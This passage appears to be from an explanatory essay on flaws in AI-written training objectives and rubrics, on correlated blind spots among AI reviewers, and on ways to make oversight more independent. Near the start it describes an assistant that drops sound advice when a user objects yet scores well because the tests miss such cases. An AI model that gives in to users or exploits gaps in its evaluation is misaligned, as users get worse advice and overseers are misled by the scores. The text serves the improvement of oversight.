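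The danger is greater when one system writes both the objective and the solution. Suppose the system takes "giving in" to mean changing a factual answer, so it writes a test made up of factual questions and trains the assistant on similar ones. The assistant may still drop sound advice about a job offer as soon as the user objects, yet get an excellent score because neither the training nor the test covers such cases. *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates two ways such gaps arise in AI-written rubrics. A missing criterion leaves a factual error unchecked, and a vague one lets a wrong answer pass.

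Adding reviewers helps only with errors they don't share. Suppose each AI reviewer misses 20% of the flaws in an objective. If their misses were independent, two reviewers would both miss only 4%. But suppose 10% of the flaws are invisible to every model, perhaps because the models learned from similar text, and each reviewer misses one in nine of the rest. The share that *k* reviewers all miss is then

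$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\frac{1}{9}\right)^k$$

This is 20% for one reviewer, 11% for two and still 10% for ten.

Reviewers can be more independent if they see different information, even when they run on the same model. In one step of Tkachenko and colleagues' method, a reviewer saw a task and a deliberately weak response, but not the rubric, and listed the response's defects. The system then added criteria for the defects that the rubric had missed. This step produced the largest single gain in agreement with experts, from 0.362 to 0.388. While building pAI/MSc, Abdelmoneum and colleagues similarly noticed that when the agents working on theory and experiments shared too much context early on, each began to overlook what the others overlooked. Letting them exchange information only at set points led to better papers.

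An automatic check can also introduce bias. Tkachenko and colleagues drop any criterion that a weaker model meets more often than a stronger one by over ten percentage points, because such a criterion probably rewards the wrong thing. This removes many bad criteria, but it would also remove a good one, such as one for admitting uncertainty, if the stronger model really were worse at it.

Proof checkers and programs that run an agent's code don't share a language model's misunderstandings, but they test only what someone wrote down. AI reviewers that look for loopholes may miss an error in the source. Customers' reactions can show that the objective didn't match what was wanted, though only after release. The people who wanted the answer can catch this earlier, but they have limited time to read transcripts.

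The company could save its staff some time by having models from two different developers write objectives separately, then scoring the same transcripts with both objectives. Staff would read the transcripts on which the two scores differ most, since people often find it easier to judge a conversation than a formula. Those disagreements won't reveal anything both models overlooked, so staff should also read some transcripts chosen at random, including ones that score well on both objectives.
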